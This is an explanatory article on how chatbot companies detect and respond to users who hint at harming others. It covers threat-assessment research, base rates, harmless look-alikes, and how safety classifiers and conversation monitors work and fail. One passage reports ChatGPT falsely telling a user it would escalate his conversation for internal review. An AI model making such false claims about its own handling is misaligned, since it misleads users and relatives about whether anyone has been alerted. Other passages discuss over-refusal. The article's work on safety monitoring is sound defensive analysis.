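# How chatbots should respond to users who hint at harming other people

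## What is an indirect signal of intent to harm others?

People talk to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about their lives, including about people they are angry with. Most of that anger does not lead to violence, but occasionally a user writes to a chatbot before hurting someone. The companies that run chatbots must decide how to handle such conversations without knowing what the user will do. That decision is easiest when the user announces a plan, but users often only hint at one.

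An indirect signal is a message, or a pattern of messages, that suggests, without saying so, that the user may intend to harm someone. It consists of risk cues, which are single observable features of a conversation, such as a named grievance or a deadline, that raise the estimated risk of violence. The signal is evidence of intent, but the user may not intend any harm. Many harmless messages, such as venting, crime fiction and questions about the news, resemble risk cues. These look-alikes make up much of what a search for danger will find.

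### What sets it apart

An explicit threat states the intent to harm. *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese account that draws on the *Palm Beach Post*, describes a Florida case from May 2026. According to the arrest warrant, a financial analyst typed into ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The meaning of that statement is clear, though somebody still has to judge whether he meant it.

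A request for help with violence is a request for instructions, tactics or planning that would make an attack easier. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Answering them would be dangerous regardless of what the user has revealed about himself. A user who sends an indirect signal may request nothing, or only something anyone could look up, so a refusal by itself protects nobody.

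Some people have intrusive thoughts, which are unwanted, distressing images of hurting somebody. A user who writes "I keep picturing myself pushing a stranger and it terrifies me" is open about violence but does not intend any. How plainly a message mentions violence is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its writer is.

A signal of self-harm points to danger for the user, while a signal of intent to harm others points to danger for someone else. Both can occur together. The warrant in the Florida case also describes the analyst's plan to kill himself after killing his former girlfriend. But companies have handled the two kinds of signal differently, especially in whom they notify. OpenAI said in a post on helping people in crisis that human reviewers might refer an imminent threat to others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

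The line between explicit and indirect signals is blurry even in test material. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the Swiss model Apertus, includes a test scenario called "Indirect Harm to Others". In one prompt, a user is so angry at a thieving roommate that he might "do something". In another, a user is thinking of confronting an abusive partner with a knife, which many readers would call explicit. A language model generated these prompts and the Apertus safety team did not endorse them, so they are weak evidence of where experts would draw the line.

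Some of the vocabulary comes from threat assessment, the professional practice of judging whether a person is moving toward violence and how to prevent it. In *The School Shooter*, a monograph the FBI published in 2000, FBI agent O'Toole sorted threats into direct, indirect, veiled and conditional ones. Her example of an indirect threat is "If I wanted to, I could kill everyone at this school!" That speaker is still making a threat, though tentatively, whereas an indirect signal in a chatbot conversation may contain no threat at all, and the person in danger usually doesn't read it.

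Making a threat is different from posing one. Few people who carried out targeted attacks in schools and workplaces had directly threatened their target beforehand, according to the Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit*. Many had told someone else that they intended to harm the target, which practitioners call leakage.

### Four kinds of indirect signal

The most familiar indirect signal is veiled wording, which implies harm without stating it. O'Toole gives the example of a veiled threat, "We would be better off without you around anymore." Similarly, a user might complain about a colleague and add, "he won't be a problem much longer." The user may mean only that the colleague is moving to another department.

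A signal that combines grievance with fixation builds up more slowly. For example, a user writes every night for two weeks about the landlord who evicted him, and keeps returning to the story of a man who attacked his own landlord years ago. No single message is alarming, but together they suggest that the user has a grievance and is preoccupied with a violent precedent. OpenAI now treats fixation itself as grounds for action. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The announcement did not define the warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

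Earlier messages can make a neutral question worrying. For example, a user might talk for an hour about a former friend who "has it coming", then ask how long the drive to the friend's town takes. Many people ask chatbots about driving times with no intent to harm anyone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that looks ordinary can mean something very different after signs of distress or harmful intent.

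The hardest pattern to notice is visible only across separate conversations. For example, a user might write on Monday that a teacher ruined his life, then ask in a new chat on Thursday which evenings the school is open to visitors. A model with access only to Thursday's chat has no reason to treat him differently from any parent. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

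Real conversations will often mix these kinds.

### The manager and the Friday question

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot, over several messages, about a manager who humiliated him in front of his team. He goes over what the manager said and who laughed. He writes that the manager "will regret it". Then he asks when people usually leave the office on Fridays.

The user may simply be about to resign. He may believe the manager will regret losing him, and want to clear his desk on Friday after his colleagues have left so he doesn't have to explain himself. But he could also be planning to harm the manager on Friday, and want to know when the manager will be alone or leaving the building.

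Every part of the exchange fits both a harmful and an innocent reading. "Will regret it" is veiled, but people often say it about lawsuits and resignations. Without the question about Friday, the earlier messages are an ordinary complaint about work, and the question means little on its own. If he had waited a day and asked in a new chat, only a system with access to both conversations could have connected them. His question is also slightly odd, since a man who works in an office usually knows when it empties, but he may work remotely or on a different shift, or be new there.

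The answer, around five o'clock, would help him very little. Whether to give it matters much less than what else the chatbot should say and whether anyone else should learn of the conversation.

### Where a response can happen

The model replies first, and most users never get any other response. It works from the current conversation and sometimes a safety summary or other stored context. It can answer, refuse, ask what the user means, try to calm things down or suggest someone to talk to. It can also give a safe completion, which helps with the safe part of a request and withholds the part that could enable harm. In the manager's case, it could ask the man what he has planned for Friday, but it can't check what he says.

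People also shouldn't rely on a chatbot's own account of how a conversation is handled internally. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had fed for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report the episode to OpenAI, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation internally for review. Adler lists this among its false promises. A user who hints at violence, or a worried relative reading the conversation, could be similarly misled about whether a person has been alerted.

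OpenAI says it also scans content and behaviour for possible violations, using automated tools such as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. When these tools flag a conversation or an account, trained reviewers look at the messages, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. Escalation means passing a case from automated systems to human reviewers, or from either to specialists. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case on for a deeper investigation. The company can also make a referral, which means choosing to tell police about a user without first being asked. OpenAI says its criteria allow a referral even when the user has not stated a target, means or timing, so an indirect signal can in principle lead to one.

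Staff can therefore read more than the model does in a single chat, and think for longer. In the manager's case, they might find a month of similar messages or a draft resignation letter. They still know only what the user typed into one company's product. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny group of staff who cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

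People outside the company, including police, parents, friends, colleagues and the person at risk, can learn things that no chat log contains and do things no company can, from having a quiet conversation to making an arrest. 爱范儿 reports that detectives in the Florida case compared the ChatGPT logs with the text messages the analyst had sent directly to his former girlfriend, found a consistent pattern and concluded that the threat was credible. OpenAI could not have made that comparison. Similarly, an officer or a personnel manager could find out in one phone call whether the man with the Friday question had handed in his notice.

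Outsiders usually can't see the conversation. The FBI's *How to spot signs of targeted violence in schools*, a leaflet for people close to a potential attacker, warns that they will never have the complete picture but may hold a key piece of it. The chatbot company also has an incomplete picture, but it holds a different piece. Police can ask the company for its information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests, across every sort of case. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but since July 2026 they receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

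A case can pass through all three places. According to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged a Florida woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a person reviewed them, and the case then reached the police. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when the article appeared. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome. The figure doesn't show how many of those users had only hinted at harm or how many were dangerous.

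### Two ways to be wrong

One possible error is to miss a dangerous user, because the model keeps helping, a reviewer dismisses the flag, or nobody tells the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI banned the account of the later attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without alerting the police, and that its chief executive apologised for this. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a system or a person treats a harmless user or conversation as dangerous. The mildest form is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request or treating it with suspicion. At worst, police are sent to the home of someone who was only venting.

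According to O'Toole, schools that responded to every threat in the same way risked underestimating serious threats and punishing or stigmatising students who posed no danger. A chatbot company that becomes more suspicious of all users will miss fewer dangerous ones but mistreat more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better information, and the user's wording provides only some of it.

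O'Toole observes that anyone can write something sinister, and that the message alone does not establish whether the writer has the intention, ability or means to act. She found no established link between the emotional intensity of a threat and the risk that the person will carry it out. In her FBI unit's experience, specific and plausible details are a better indication of that risk, but indirect signals tend to omit them. She also writes that when very few people commit a kind of violence and a great many show the features associated with it, there is no reliable way to identify the few.

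Reading each phrase in context helps, but it isn't always enough. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which presents a system for detecting harmful dialogue, argues that single words are poor indicators and that a detector has to interpret them within the conversation. It also reports that both human annotators and automated detectors can fail when the connection between a phrase and its context is implicit. The Friday question poses this problem because the user never links the closing time to the manager.

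Some evidence suggests that chatbots tend to miss warning signs when users speak vaguely. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested language models on simulated conversations with delusional users, in explicit and implicit versions. With implicit wording, the models scored higher on enabling harm (an average of 0.82, against 0.56 with explicit wording) and much lower on offering safety interventions (1.55 against 2.89). The scenarios centred on delusions, and the models are now more than a year old, so these numbers can't be applied directly to hints of violence against others. But models plausibly do worse with vague hints of violence too, because they have less to react to.

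A model can also make the opposite mistake and be too cautious with a user whose harmless purpose it does not know. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) builds a benchmark from queries that seem harmful but have a benign purpose. It tests a model on each query with and without the purpose stated, and also in longer conversations where the user either explains himself or merely pushes back. It scores each reply for usefulness and safety to measure how much help an explanation restores. However, every user in the benchmark is harmless. Outside it, a man who is planning an attack can give the same explanation for his question about Friday as the man who is planning to resign.

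## What do such hints reveal about the risk of violence?

Threat assessors, like chatbots, cannot check what someone intends. They therefore also consider the person's behavior, recent events in their life and what people around them have noticed, not just the wording of a message. According to the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), the purpose of this work is to intervene early, not to predict who will become violent.

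### How assessors judge risk

Many assessors picture targeted violence as the end of a pathway that starts with a grievance and passes through ideation, planning and preparation. In ideation, the person comes to see violence as an answer to the grievance. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, defines several of these stages. A grievance is a sense of having been wronged, whether or not the wrong was real, and unlike passing anger, it can take over a person's thinking. Planning means deciding to attack and thinking about how to do it, so it may leave no outward trace. Preparation means obtaining what the attack requires, which other people may notice.

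Most people with a grievance never progress towards violence. Those who do often plan it over days or longer. Of the 34 shooters whose planning Silver and his co-authors could date, 26 had planned for at least a week. That leaves time to intervene if somebody recognises what is happening. The man with the Friday question clearly has a grievance. His remark that the manager "will regret it" might be ideation, and his question might be planning. But an assessor would look for something harder to explain innocently, such as a sudden effort to obtain a weapon.

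The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues have described eight warning behaviours, patterns that tend to appear before an attack. The definitions here largely follow *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*.

- **Pathway:** researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack.
- **Fixation:** an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, along with decline at work or in social life.
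- **Identification:** seeing oneself as a warrior or as the agent of a cause, or identifying with earlier attackers.
- **Novel aggression:** a first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, often to test whether one is capable of it.
- **Energy burst:** more frequent or more varied activity related to the target, even if each activity is innocuous.
- **Leakage:** telling a third party about an intent to harm a target.
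- **Last resort:** signs that the person feels compelled to act violently and sees no alternative.
- **Directly communicated threat:** telling the target or the police beforehand about an intent to do harm.

*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) reports that four of these behaviours have distinguished attackers from non-attackers in several studies, with medium to large effects: pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Fixation, leakage and direct threats are not among the four, although they are probably the easiest to detect in what someone types. A chatbot company that reacts mainly to fixation and hints of intent is therefore relying on some of the weaker indicators.

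This research has limits. Meloy developed the assessment tool that uses the eight behaviours, and much of the evidence concerns terrorists and people whom security services were already worried about. Amman and colleagues acknowledge that the tool still lacks truly prospective studies, which would assess people first and then wait to see who attacks. They have better evidence for using some structured tool, because such tools outperformed unstructured judgement in a meta-analysis they cite of 31 studies and more than 45,000 risk judgements.

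The attacker studies also support the distinction between making a threat and posing one. Of the 40 shooters in the FBI study who had an identifiable target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target beforehand, almost always in person. Most of the 63 shooters in the full study had made no threat to a target. Silver and colleagues warn assessors against taking comfort from the absence of a direct threat or treating the presence of one as conclusive. They cite earlier research in which direct threats did not correlate with later targeted violence.

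Even the attackers who made threats often left out the details. In the Secret Service study, 41 of 180 attackers had threatened their eventual target, but only 16 of those 41 had specified where they would strike and 14 had specified when. So although detail should raise concern, as O'Toole advises, a lack of it is little reason to be less concerned.

### What attackers had revealed

The FBI study draws on police files about 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers left out attacks that appeared spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. They found leakage in 35 cases (56%), including seven of the eight shooters under 18. The 56% includes hints, because the researchers counted innuendo and boasts as leakage as well as stated plans, whether or not the speaker meant to give anything away. One shooter talked to a petrol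 station clerk about killing "a family". Only 16 of the 40 shooters with a target had leaked an intent to harm that target.

On average, each shooter had shown four or five behaviours that worried somebody. The people closest to the shooters were the most likely to notice. Partners noticed worrying behaviour in 13 of the 15 shooters who were in a relationship, schoolmates in 11 of the 12 who were students, and family members in 43 of all 63 shooters. Only six shooters had worried someone they knew online, although online habits have changed since 2013.

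People who noticed concerning behaviour seldom responded effectively. Someone raised the behaviour with the shooter directly in 83% of cases, and someone who had noticed did nothing in 54%. Somebody told the police about a concerning behaviour in 41% of cases, but no bystander told them about leakage. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases*, a study of attacks in Germany, found that schoolmates dismissed what they had heard because they doubted that the person was capable of it, assumed that he had no access to weapons or thought that there was plenty of time. One said that the future attacker's problems had seemed manageable.

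The Secret Service study covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each injured or killed at least three people. Of the 180 attackers, 119 (66%) had made threats or other concerning communications beforehand, and 42 had done so online. Relatives had observed these communications in 73 cases. People more distantly connected to the attacker, such as local officials and members of online communities, had observed them in 71.

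Of the 119, 65 made their first concerning communication more than two years before the attack, and 44 made one on the day itself. A hint is therefore weak evidence of how soon an attack might come, and a record that covers only the past few weeks would miss the first communication in many of these cases.

### Why these figures do not give the odds

It is tempting to read the FBI's 56% as the danger posed by someone who hints at violence. But the researchers started with people who had attacked and counted how many had leaked. A chatbot company starts with someone who has hinted and wants to know whether he will attack. The two quantities are related by Bayes' rule:

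P(attack | hint) = P(hint | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(hint)

The attacker studies estimate only the first term on the right, the probability that an attacker will have hinted. The company also needs to know how common attacks are and how common hints are among everyone, including people who will never hurt anybody. Because attacks are far rarer than hints, the chance that a given hint comes from a future attacker is far below 56%. For the same reason, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

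A comparison group would show whether leakage is informative at all. If 56% of equally aggrieved people who never attacked anyone had also leaked, leakage would not help identify attackers. Silver and his co-authors could not rule this out, because they made almost no comparisons with other populations. They call their study "purely descriptive" and warn readers not to use its findings as a checklist. The Secret Service likewise notes that most people who behave in the ways it describes will never commit such an attack. Of the attackers it studied, 93% had experienced a significant stressor in the previous five years, but so have many other people.

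Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Amman and colleagues examined the man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, and found that he showed 72% of the indicators in their tool. Yet the few people who knew him did not know he was planning an attack, and nobody had identified him as a threat. The researchers could use everything that investigators and clinicians learned afterwards, while somebody assessing him a month before the attack would have had much less information.

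### What happened after threats in schools

School studies are more relevant to the company's question because they start with a threat and follow what happens next. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, led the development of one widely studied approach in 2001. A school team interviews people and gathers information, then classifies the threat as transient (not serious) or substantive (serious enough to need protective action). In *School Threat Assessment* (2022), Cornell describes threats ranging from figures of speech, jokes and fleeting anger to attempts to intimidate and warnings of impending violence.

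The University of Virginia describes a Virginia study in which students attempted to carry out 62 of 1,865 threats (3.3%). None of the attempts caused serious injury, though some led to fights. Students were 12 times more likely to carry out threats that teams had classified as serious. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate in Florida, where 1,533 of the 14,126 cases analysed (10.9%) led to an attack. In 38 cases, the attack caused a serious injury.

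Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reviews this research and finds that attempt rates ranged from 2.5% to 17% across studies. In the two largest studies, students attempted violence after 7% to 8% of transient threats, compared with roughly 22% to 33% of substantive ones. The classification was also a far better indicator of risk than the student's characteristics. In Florida, the odds of an attack were about 12 or 13 times higher for substantive threats than for cases where the team found no threat, while characteristics such as ethnicity, being in high school or receiving subsidised meals raised the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

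These results suggest that people who gather information about a threat can sort the serious from the trivial reasonably well, though far from perfectly. Raters who independently classified 148 of the Virginia cases agreed 70% of the time, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*. Daviess describes a Colorado student who killed another student and himself in 2013, after a school team had assessed him as a low-level risk. Cornell and Maeng (2020) disclose in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* that Cornell is the main developer of the model they evaluate.

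The 10.9% rate also doesn't apply directly to chatbot users. Much of the violence it counts was minor. In a similar study of 166 schools in five states, 102 of 177 completed attacks injured nobody and seven caused serious injury. The teams' interventions may have prevented some attacks, so the rate without them could be higher. But every student in these studies had worried somebody enough to prompt an assessment. A user who makes one bitter remark to a chatbot hasn't been singled out in this way, so his risk is probably much lower.

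### How common violent thoughts are

Most people seem to have imagined killing someone. When the psychologists Kenrick and Sheets asked university students in 1993, as many as 79% of the men and 66% of the women reported homicidal thoughts or fantasies, according to Iowa State University. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss found higher rates. According to a passage quoted in the Dayton Daily News, his 2005 book reports that 91% of men and 84% of women have had at least one vivid homicidal fantasy. The University of Texas at Austin (2005) describes his research as the largest study of such fantasies, with 5,000 participants, 375 of them murderers.

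Lifetime figures include people who thought about killing someone only once, decades ago. The University of Cambridge reports a narrower measure from a study that followed teenagers into adulthood. At age 20, 14% of the men and 5.5% of the women had thought within the past month about killing someone they knew. Being a victim of other people's harmful behaviour was linked to such thoughts, but general misfortunes such as money troubles had no significant effect.

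Most people imagine killing someone at some time, so a user's admission that he has imagined killing his boss is less informative than what he does with the thought. Matt DeLisi, a criminologist at Iowa State, says that for most people such thoughts are short-lived and arise from a dispute. He becomes concerned when someone starts to consider when killing would be appropriate, work through its consequences or mentally rehearse it. His research found that offenders with homicidal ideation were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes. The same thought may therefore deserve more weight in someone with a record of serious offending, but a chatbot usually can't know whether a user has one.

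### The main look-alikes

**Venting** is what most commonly resembles a real threat. Someone who has just had a row may write that he could strangle his brother, then ask for a recipe an hour later. It is reassuring if his anger fades or turns towards solving the problem, but worrying if it lasts for weeks, settles on one person and leads to practical questions about that person's movements.

**Fiction** can be as violent as its author likes, and a thriller writer has good reason to ask how a character would feel before a murder. A story is worrying when its victim, setting and grievance all match the user's own life, especially when the user needs details to be accurate in reality. Still, fiction doesn't rule out a risk of violence, since some of the attackers the Secret Service studied had written lyrics or novellas about violent fantasies.

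Students, journalists and true-crime listeners **research** the same subjects as potential attackers. In the FBI study, 13 of 63 shooters had studied past attacks, and the researchers couldn't determine whether many of the others had. Curiosity about why an attack happened is normal, but the Secret Service found that 26 of the attackers it studied had an intense interest in earlier mass attacks or serial killers, and often identified with the perpetrators or wanted to outdo them.

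Dark humour depends on an audience that knows the speaker. Daviess mentions a 10-year-old who was arrested for joking comments that others took as serious threats. People also mistake serious statements for jokes. One man who later killed nine people in a bar district had sung in a band with sexually violent lyrics, which the other members saw as a joke but he reportedly took seriously. Someone who is joking will usually drop the subject or explain themselves when asked, but someone with something to hide can do the same.

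*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excludes several of these look-alikes from its label for violent intent, which doesn't cover fiction, role-play, video games, metaphorical violence or past intentions. The label also requires the user to explicitly threaten, plan or express a desire for physical violence. These rules make the labels cleaner, but they also exclude most indirect signals.

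People with harm-themed obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can send some of the most alarming messages, even though they have no wish to hurt anyone. A new mother with the condition might have repeated images of stabbing her baby, hide the kitchen knives and ask a chatbot every night whether she is dangerous. A detector could flag that repetition as fixation. But she finds the thought horrifying and tries to get rid of it, whereas a person with what Meloy and his colleague Rahman call an extreme overvalued belief relishes the belief, defends it and may act violently because of it. Distress doesn't prove that someone is safe, though. Someone who hears a voice ordering him to attack a neighbour may also be terrified, and he needs urgent help.

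**Abuse victims thinking about self-defence** may write about hurting a named person they live with, and they have an obvious grievance. The violence they describe is usually conditional ("if he comes at me again"), and they also ask about getting away, protecting their children or what the law allows. A plan to attack the abuser while he poses no immediate danger would be more worrying. But the user is often the person most at risk. According to the University of Texas, 88% of women killed by a partner they had left had been stalked first. A chatbot that treats such a user only as a potential attacker could fail someone who needs protection.

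**People worried about someone else** repeat another person's threats. A father might paste in his son's messages about classmates and ask whether he should be concerned. The intent is the son's, so the father is a recipient of leakage, and what he does next could prevent an attack. In the FBI study, people in his position often did nothing. Treating him as a suspect would give him a reason to stop asking. A user can attribute his own thoughts to a friend, but a worried person normally wants to know how to help or whom to tell.

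### Does telling a chatbot count as leakage?

Leakage, as usually defined, requires a third party to learn of the intent. A chatbot isn't a person, and no human reads most conversations with one, so by that definition a confession to ChatGPT is closer to a diary entry. But researchers have treated diaries inconsistently. Silver and his co-authors include journals among the places where leakage can appear. The Secret Service has a separate count for the 40 attackers who left journals, videos, notes and other material that nobody had seen before the attack.

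The concept of "leaking" fits chatbots better than the narrower "leakage". *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes the two, defining leaking as any statement or behaviour that reveals violent fantasies, intentions or preparations, and that third parties who might disapprove could observe early enough for someone to intervene. Company staff can observe many chats, so these could qualify even if nobody has looked, but chats that staff have no access to would not.

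Findings about leakage to other people may not hold for chatbots. Telling a friend about a wish to kill someone could end the friendship or lead to a call to the police. Telling a chatbot feels private, so many more harmless people may do it, which would make each such message weaker evidence of danger. But a person who really is planning an attack may also reveal more to a chatbot, because he wants its help. His chats could show research and planning that he would never mention to a friend, and this pathway behaviour distinguishes attackers better than leakage does.

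Some recent cases fit this pattern. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months to prepare. The man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had written to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens legally to school shooters. He also asked when the student union would be busiest, which is an ordinary question on its own.

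Threat assessors have begun to describe what they find in such logs. Mother Jones interviewed five leading practitioners in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people use a chatbot both to validate their feelings and to put together a plan. Another interviewee, who has psychiatric expertise, had seen half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible workplace violence. He thought that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful. If these practitioners are right, a chat log can record someone becoming more dangerous, partly because of the conversation itself. But one of them cautioned that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence.

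Chats can also contain signs that nobody else has seen. The research network GNET examined a cluster of extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026 and concluded that, in nearly all of them, existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the use of AI. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* similarly argues that AI systems may encounter private signs of planning before anyone has made a public threat. But the practitioners' cases and GNET's incidents were all serious enough to attract attention, and neither collection shows how many users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. In the half-dozen cases the psychiatric specialist described, the chatbot activity came to light only after an investigation had begun, so something other than the chats had prompted it.

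## How can a system detect hints, and how often will it be wrong?

A company that wants to find worrying chats before anyone reports them has to search an enormous number of conversations, so software screens them first. The software estimates how concerning a piece of text is and sends anything above a threshold to a slower model or a person. Detectors differ mainly in how much text they assess and how they estimate concern. Both choices affect how a detector would rate the messages from the man who complained about his manager and then asked when people leave the office on Fridays.

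### Classifiers that process one message at a time

The cheapest detectors are small classifiers that process single messages. To build one, developers label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe under a policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. It can run quickly on every message, but developers have to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

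A classifier can also detect only what its categories cover. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on multilingual moderation, lists the categories of several existing tools. OpenAI's include violent content that glorifies suffering, graphic violence and harassment, none of which fits a man asking when an office empties. In the manager's case, a classifier that scores each message separately might rate "will regret it" as mildly threatening and the Friday question as harmless, but it would miss the connection between them.

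*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) tested several detectors on dialogues in which the harm was often implicit. Two models built to detect explicit toxicity performed poorly, and Llama Guard 3, a more general safety classifier, did only moderately better. Implicit harm is hard to detect because it rarely involves obviously toxic words. That applies equally to a user's hints, although the detectors were tested on finding harmful replies rather than harmful intentions.

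### Models that apply a written policy

A reasoning model can apply a written policy directly. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for anyone to download. It takes a policy and some content, which can be a full chat, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Developers can change a rule by editing the policy, without needing new examples.

In the manager's case, the result would depend heavily on the policy's wording. If the policy covers only users who state an intention to hurt someone, the model should let the conversation pass, because the man hasn't stated one. A broader policy might cover any user who expresses a grievance against a particular person and then asks about that person's routine. The model would probably flag him under that policy, but it would also flag a woman who complains that her ex-husband is always late and then asks when his flight lands.

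OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. The ready-made policies that OpenAI published with the post cover subjects such as graphic violence and violent role-play, but not hints that a user may hurt someone.

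OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting a case as correct only if the model got every label right. The larger version scored 46.3%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal equivalent, scored 52.2%. This is a strict test, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Newer models probably do better. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could outperform models that read the policy.

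The model's reasoning lets a reviewer check how it reached a decision, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. A reviewer in the manager's case would need to read what the man wrote instead of relying on the model's account of it.

Reasoning models are also slow and expensive. In some launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small classifiers to pick out relevant content and then applies Safety Reasoner to what they find. The classifiers have high recall, so they miss little, but high recall usually means picking out a lot of harmless content too.

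This arrangement can greatly reduce costs. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) combined a cheap classifier with a language model as judge. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the combination needed 97.1% fewer calls to the judge than sending it everything. Their detectors look for eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies and don't assess the user's intent, so the result is evidence of savings, not of how well the arrangement catches hints. The judge also never receives what the classifier lets through, so if the classifier finds nothing in the man's messages, a better judge makes no difference.

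### Scores with an adjustable threshold

Many detectors return only "safe" or "unsafe", which builds one level of caution into the model. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that returns a risk score from 0 to 100 instead. The scale has five tiers of 20 points each: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The company using the model then picks a threshold. At 20, the system flags everything above benign. At 40, it flags moderate content and above, and at 60, only high and extreme.

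Most public training data is labelled safe or unsafe but not scored, so the researchers had a large language model score the examples against a written rubric, then adjusted the scores to fit the original labels. They trained FlexGuard partly by rewarding it for coming close to the adjusted scores. On a sample of users' prompts, the adjusted scores agreed with human annotators' judgements 72% of the time.

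Ding and colleagues tested whether detectors stay accurate as the standard changes. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the detector flags). Qwen3Guard, a rival model, scored 83.0 on users' prompts under the strict standard but 67.1 under the loose one, even with its threshold tuned for each. FlexGuard, also with tuned thresholds, scored between 78.3 and 84.0. A company using FlexGuard could therefore change how cautious it is without replacing the detector.

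The rubric's criteria include how clear the intent is, how complete the action is and how far the harm extends. An indirect signal is, by definition, weak on clarity of intent. FlexGuard would presumably give the Friday question a score near zero, and Ding and colleagues tested its handling of user input only on single English prompts. Suppose someone adapted it to whole conversations and the man scored 30. A threshold of 40 would miss him. Lowering it to 20 would flag him, but it would also flag everyone else whose bitterness about work scores 30. The score measures severity, so 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of violence.

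### Detectors that process the whole conversation

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the whole conversation so far to label each new message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. The label serves only as triage, because separating real risk from false alarms takes more thorough reasoning. The researchers generated test conversations from patient profiles and had doctoral-level psychologists label each turn.

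In the manager's case, this kind of detector would receive the question about Friday along with the mention of humiliation and the phrase "will regret it", so it would have as much information as a person reading the same chat. It still couldn't tell whether the user was planning to resign or to attack someone, but it could flag the question for a closer look.

Another approach is to measure how a conversation changes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework that tracks risk across a whole session, partly by measuring semantic drift. A model turns the original intent and the current turn into vectors, and drift is the cosine distance between them, which ranges from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions. A user who moved from complaining about his manager to asking about office hours would show some drift. But a user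 who moved from his manager to a lasagne recipe would probably show more, so the measure is of little use without a judgement about where the conversation is heading.

Some companies run the detector separately from the chatbot. Ash, the mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), has a suicide-risk classifier that monitors the user's text without access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. When the system confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. A similar detector for violence could be useful if a chatbot had spent an hour agreeing that a user's manager deserved to be hurt, because the chatbot's replies could not influence the detector. But the detector would not have the chatbot's messages that the user was responding to, so it could not determine what a reply like "Yes, on Friday" meant.

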